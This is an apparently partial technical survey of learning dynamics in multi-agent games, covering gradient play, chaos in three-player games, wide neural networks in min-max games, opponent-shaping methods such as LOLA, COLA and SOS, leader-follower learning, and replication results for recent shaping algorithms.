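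Finding an equilibrium of a general Markov game with more than two players is computationally intractable. Ma (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*, studies an easier class in which players interact in pairs and payoffs sum to zero across the network. The players update their policies using an optimistic rule with an entropy term that rewards randomness. Ma proves that, in finite-horizon games, the final policies are within ε of equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε iterations.

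Suppose that at an equilibrium of some other Markov game, each player chooses one action in every state, strictly prefers it to the alternatives, and visits every state. Any change of policy then lowers that player's payoff to first order, so the equilibrium is sharp, like the duopoly at full capacity, and attracts nearby play. Sampling complicates this, because the variance of a gradient estimate for an action with probability p is of order 1/p. Players therefore need to keep trying unpromising actions occasionally.

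Equilibria with mixed policies may not attract play at all, and policy gradient also avoids some equilibria of linear-quadratic games. More complicated behaviour is possible too. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, is gradient play in a three-player game. One set of payoffs that produces it is

u1 = 10(x1x2 − x1²/2)

u2 = x1x2(28 − x3) − x2²/2

u3 = x1x2x3 − (4/3)x3².

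Each of these is concave in the player's own strategy, so chaos doesn't require the non-concave payoffs that neural networks bring.

### Neural networks that hide a simpler game

Sometimes a game that looks complicated in terms of network weights is simple in terms of the networks' outputs. Suppose player 1's strategy in the running example is the output of a tiny network with one weight, x1 = θ1² − 1. When x2 = 0, player 1's payoff as a function of θ1 has peaks at −1 and 1 and a valley between them. If player 1 follows its gradient in θ1, the chain rule shows that its output changes at the rate

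dx1/dt = 4θ1²·v1(x).

The output therefore follows the ordinary pseudo-gradient, but at a speed that depends on θ1. If θ1 is zero, player 1 stays at x1 = −1 whatever its payoffs are.

With many weights and outputs, the factor 4θ1² becomes the matrix MMᵀ, where M contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. This matrix can change the direction of movement as well as the speed, so a well-behaved game in the outputs (the hidden game) doesn't guarantee convergence. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) discusses earlier examples where plain gradient play diverges even though the hidden game is convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser.

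Players that use two-layer neural networks can still provably converge to a Nash equilibrium if the networks are wide enough. The proof assumes that the hidden game is zero-sum, with a strongly convex cost for each player's own outputs and a bilinear term that connects the players. If the players take turns updating their weights and start from suitably scaled random weights, they converge exponentially fast with high probability.

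The proof shows that the networks never reach a point like θ1 = 0:

1. At a random start, M is very likely to be well-conditioned, meaning that the weights can move the outputs in every direction at a reasonable speed. This remains true within some distance R of the start.
2. Within that region, neither player's gradient can be small unless the player is close to a best response.
3. A weighted sum of two gaps, which is zero at equilibrium, therefore shrinks by a constant factor per round. This limits the total distance that the weights can travel.
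4. If the networks are wide enough, that distance is less than R, so the weights never leave the region.

The required width is of order n³/d for n training examples with d inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each would need about 10 million hidden units. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis note that the fourth step implies that training starts mildly close to equilibrium, which limits what the theorem can explain about training from poor starting points.

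They acknowledge that common practice differs in other ways, since networks are usually deep and training often runs many steps for one player inside each step of the other. The theorem also doesn't explain the auction experiments, where several bidders updated simultaneously in games that weren't zero-sum. But it gives a plausible reason why large networks can be easier to train against each other than would be expected from their non-concave payoffs.

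### Taking the opponent's learning into account

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) drops gradient play's assumption that opponents keep their strategies fixed. A LOLA player predicts that its opponent will take a gradient step of size η and accounts for how its own strategy will affect that step. Methods that aim to influence opponents' learning in this way are known as opponent shaping.

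With one number per player, player 1 considers the payoff u1(x1, x2 + η·v2(x)), which to first order is

u1(x) + η·v2(x)·∂u1/∂x2.

Foerster and colleagues differentiate this with respect to x1 but hold ∂u1/∂x2 fixed, since they want to isolate player 1's influence on the opponent's step. Player 1 then follows

v1(x) + η·(∂u1/∂x2)·(∂v2/∂x1).

The last factor is how much player 2's slope changes when player 1 moves. The factor before it is how much player 1 benefits when player 2 moves.

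In the running example, these two factors are b and a·x1, so player 1 adds η·a·b·x1 to its gradient. Player 2 adds η·a·b·x2 by the same reasoning. The matrix of derivatives changes from J to one with rows

(−1 + ηab, a) and (b, −1 + ηab),

and its eigenvalues are −1 + ηab ± √(ab).

When ab is negative, the extra term damps the rotation. With a = −3, b = 3 and η = 0.1, the rate of approach rises from 1 to 1.9 while the rate of turning stays at 3. The largest step size at which learning converges rises from 0.2 to about 0.3. In the bilinear zero-sum game, LOLA is identical to the symplectic gradient adjustment with λ = η.

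When ab is positive, the extra term pushes the players away from the origin. If either player moves outwards, the other responds in the direction that benefits the first, so both have an added incentive to move outwards. For a = b = 0.9, gradient play converges in continuous time, but LOLA diverges once η exceeds about 0.12. For milder attraction (a = b = 1/2), LOLA diverges once η exceeds 2.

### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

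LOLA doesn't change anything in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma above. Whatever player 1 does, player 2 gains 1 by defecting, so ∂v2/∂x1 is zero and player 1 has no influence on player 2's learning.

Repeating the prisoner's dilemma can give players an incentive to cooperate. Foerster and colleagues let each player learn five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. If player 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after player 2 cooperates, player 2's payoff from cooperating rises, and player 2's next gradient step moves toward cooperation. The best-known strategy that rewards cooperation in this way is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

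With exact gradients and payoffs discounted by 0.96 per round, pairs of ordinary gradient learners averaged −1.98 per round over 50 runs, close to the payoff for mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA players averaged −1.06, and 81% played tit-for-tat. In a separate experiment, Foerster and colleagues also paired ordinary learners with LOLA players. The table shows player 1's average payoff.

| Player 1's rule | Player 2 uses gradient play | Player 2 uses LOLA |
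|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A player does better with LOLA whichever rule the other player uses. A gradient learner also benefits when its opponent switches to LOLA, though less than the opponent does. Foerster and colleagues tested whether a player could exploit LOLA by looking one level further ahead, with a rule that predicts the opponent will take LOLA steps instead of gradient steps. Against a LOLA player, this rule earned −1.17, less than LOLA's −1.04. This is some evidence against an arms race, but they didn't test opponents who search more widely than gradient-based rules do.

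A LOLA player needs its opponent's current strategy, payoffs and step size, and must calculate second derivatives. Foerster and colleagues also tried replacing the opponent's true parameters with estimates from its past actions. In the Coin Game, two players collect red and blue coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA players took their own colour about 80% of the time with the true parameters and about 60% with estimates, while gradient learners collected coins indiscriminately.

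### Shaping can move the equilibrium

In the running example, the LOLA term vanishes at the origin, so the equilibrium stays where it is, but in most games the equilibrium moves. In the Cournot duopoly from the first section, firm 1's profit falls by x1 per unit of firm 2's output, and firm 2's slope falls by 1 per unit of firm 1's output. LOLA therefore adds η·x1 to firm 1's slope. If both firms use LOLA with η = 1/2, each settles at an output of 3.6 instead of 3 and earns 6.48 instead of 9, because each expands in the expectation that the other will cut back in response.

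Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, call this behaviour "arrogant". Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face opposite ways, with payoffs

u1 = 2x1 − (x1 + x2)²

u2 = 2x2 − (x1 + x2)².

Every profile with x1 + x2 = 1 is an equilibrium, and the players' payoffs there add up to zero. LOLA players with η = 0.1 end up at x1 + x2 = 4/3, where the average loss per player is 4/9.

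One suggested cause was that each LOLA player wrongly treats the other as an ordinary gradient learner. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *COLA*, which trains neural networks to produce consistent updates, meaning that each player correctly predicts the other's step. They prove that consistent updates can still move equilibria. In the duopoly at (3, 3), for example, firm 1's own slope is zero, but firm 1 still has a reason to move if firm 2's step depends on x1 and affects firm 1's profit.

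Consistency has other benefits. COLA converged for a wider range of look-ahead rates η than LOLA. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COLA didn't find tit-for-tat, but its total payoff was close to the best possible.

An older rule, which Letcher and colleagues call LookAhead, does preserve equilibria. Each player responds to the opponent's predicted step but treats that step as given, so it ignores its own influence on it. In the running example, player 1 follows

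−x1 + a(x2 + η·v2(x)).

For a = b = 0.9, the origin is stable under LookAhead for every η below about 1.1, compared with 0.12 for LOLA. But without the shaping term, LookAhead players mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Letcher and colleagues combine LookAhead and LOLA in stable opponent shaping (SOS). Each player adds p times the shaping term to the LookAhead update, and recalculates p at every step. Players reduce p when the shaping term would oppose LookAhead too strongly, and also when v is close to zero, so the shaping shrinks near an equilibrium. In experiments, SOS led to tit-for-tat about as often as LOLA did, and it reached the correct equilibria in the tandem game.

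With small enough steps, LookAhead and SOS provably converge to any rest point they start near, if J is invertible there and its symmetric part has no positive eigenvalues. They also avoid strict saddles. The convergence theorem doesn't apply to the origin when a = 4 and b = 0.1, although plain gradient play converges there.

LOLA's result also depends on how the players parameterise their policies. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses this weakness by penalising changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters.

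### Leaders and followers

If only firm 1 uses LOLA in the duopoly, again with η = 1/2, and firm 2 uses gradient play, their outputs converge to 4.5 and 2.25. Firm 1 earns 10.125 and firm 2 about 5.06. This is the Stackelberg outcome, which would also result if firm 1 committed to its output before firm 2 responded.

In leader-follower learning, the leader aims for this outcome directly. If the follower's best response is r(x1), the leader follows the gradient of u1(x1, r(x1)), which is

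v1 + (∂u1/∂x2)·r′(x1).

LOLA uses η·∂v2/∂x1 in place of r′(x1). In the duopoly, r′ is −1/2 and ∂v2/∂x1 is −1, so the two terms are equal when η = 1/2. The leader must know the follower's payoff function, or at least how the follower responds to the leader's strategy.

A player becomes a leader by including the follower's reaction in its gradient, not just by learning slowly. Even if firm 1 learns so slowly that firm 2 always plays its best response, firm 1 still follows v1 alone, and play converges to the Nash equilibrium (3, 3).

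In a zero-sum game, the leader's total gradient, which accounts for the follower's response, equals its partial gradient when the follower is at an interior best response, because ∂u1/∂x2 is zero there. So when researchers train one network to near-optimality inside each step of the other, the outer network approximately follows the leader's total gradient without differentiating through the inner network's response.

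A leader may do better by moving away from a Nash equilibrium. In the running example, the follower's best response is b·x1, which gives the leader a payoff of (ab − 1/2)x1². If ab is between 1/2 and 1, gradient play converges to the origin, but a leader would keep moving away from it. Conversely, a leader can have reason to stay at a point that isn't a Nash equilibrium, such as the attractor from an earlier section that player 2's reactions stabilize.

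If the follower learns fast enough, play converges locally to any rest point where the leader's payoff, allowing for the follower's response, curves strictly downwards in the leader's strategy, and the follower's payoff curves strictly downwards in its own. In zero-sum games, a small move by the follower away from a rest point has no first-order effect on the leader's slope, adjusted for that response. The two curvatures alone therefore determine stability, and the only points that attract play exponentially fast are leader-follower equilibria.

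### Shaping without predicted gradients

The information that LOLA needs is rarely available outside simulations. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proposes differentiating through the opponent's beliefs instead of its parameters. There can be far fewer beliefs than network weights, and beliefs can change according to a simple formula. Advantage Alignment avoids differentiating through the opponent's update. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes it, a player weights the benefit of an action to others by how well its own past actions turned out for it.

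Model-free methods treat the opponent's learning as part of the environment. The shaping player interacts with an opponent through several of the opponent's updates, then adjusts its own policy to raise its total payoff over that period. This is still gradient ascent, but on a payoff that includes the effects of the opponent's learning.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied this to a small language model, the version of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion parameters. Two copies played repeated games by choosing single letters. The opponent updated after every 20 rounds, and the shaper after every 100. The table shows average payoffs per round in games played after training. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection gives each player 1 per round.

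| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The prisoner's dilemma outcome is far from a Nash equilibrium, since the opponent could get at least 1 by always defecting. In Stag Hunt, where both players do best if they coordinate on the riskier action, shaping helped both. An agent can therefore use shaping to exploit its opponent or to coordinate with it, depending on the game. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested only one small model, and the agents couldn't communicate in natural language.

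Agents may not need special shaping methods to learn to cooperate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with policies that could use the entire history of the game. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which type of opponent it faced.

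The agents learned to cooperate with each other. Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages:

- Playing against varied opponents taught an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
- This adaptability made it exploitable. A new agent that trained against a frozen copy learned to extort it, getting the copy to cooperate while keeping the larger share of the payoff.
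- When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

Agents that trained only against each other and agents that learned their opponent's identity at the start both ended up defecting. One of the two training methods was a standard form of policy gradient, which is gradient play with sampled gradients. So when ordinary learners defected against each other in earlier experiments, the outcome depended on what their policies could express and whom they trained against, as well as on the learning rule.

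It is less clear how reliable these methods are. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) reran several of them before comparing them with new rules. It reproduced the original LOLA results, with averages of −1.04 for LOLA pairs and −1.98 for ordinary learners. Advantage Alignment failed the paper's test in all three runs. M-FOS, a well-known model-free method, missed its target in the Coin Game, which was a score of at least 15.4 in two of three self-play runs. It scored 8.74, 14.44 and 22.42.

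The rerun also covered COALA-PG, an earlier method whose mechanism Weis and colleagues build on. COALA-PG shaped ordinary learners but scored 0.035 in a mixed population, against a threshold of 0.5. Some of these tests used only three runs and depend on thresholds the replicators chose, so they are better evidence that the methods are fragile than that they don't work.

### The rules compared

The convergence results in the table assume suitable step sizes.

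| Rule | What a player differentiates | What it must know about others | What it converges to | In which games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient play | Its payoff, with others fixed | Their current strategies, or nothing if it estimates slopes from payoffs | Pure Nash equilibrium | Strongly monotone games, and potential games with payoffs concave in own strategy |
| Infinitesimal gradient ascent | Its expected payoff in its action probability | The opponent's current probability | Average payoffs of a Nash equilibrium | Two players with two actions each |
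| Independent policy gradient | Its expected total payoff in its policy | Nothing beyond the states and payoffs it observes | Nash equilibrium | Markov potential games; some zero-sum Markov games with modified updates |
| Alternating steps on wide networks | The shared objective in its own weights | The opponent's latest outputs | Nash equilibrium, with high probability | Zero-sum games with a hidden strongly convex–concave structure |
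| LookAhead | Its payoff after the others' predicted steps, taking those steps as given | Their strategies and gradients | Stable rest points, locally | Smooth games where J is invertible at the rest point |
| LOLA | Its payoff after the others' predicted steps, including its influence on them | Their strategies, payoffs and step sizes | No general guarantee; often tit-for-tat | Repeated prisoner's dilemma, in experiments |
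| SOS | The same as LOLA, with less shaping near rest points | The same as LOLA | Stable rest points, locally | The same as LookAhead |
| Leader-follower learning | The leader's payoff along the follower's best response | The follower's payoffs or responses | Leader-follower equilibrium, locally, if the follower is fast | Two-player games with a smooth best response |
| Model-free shaping | Its total payoff over many of the opponent's updates | Only how the opponent plays | No general guarantee; exploitation or coordination | Small repeated games, in experiments |
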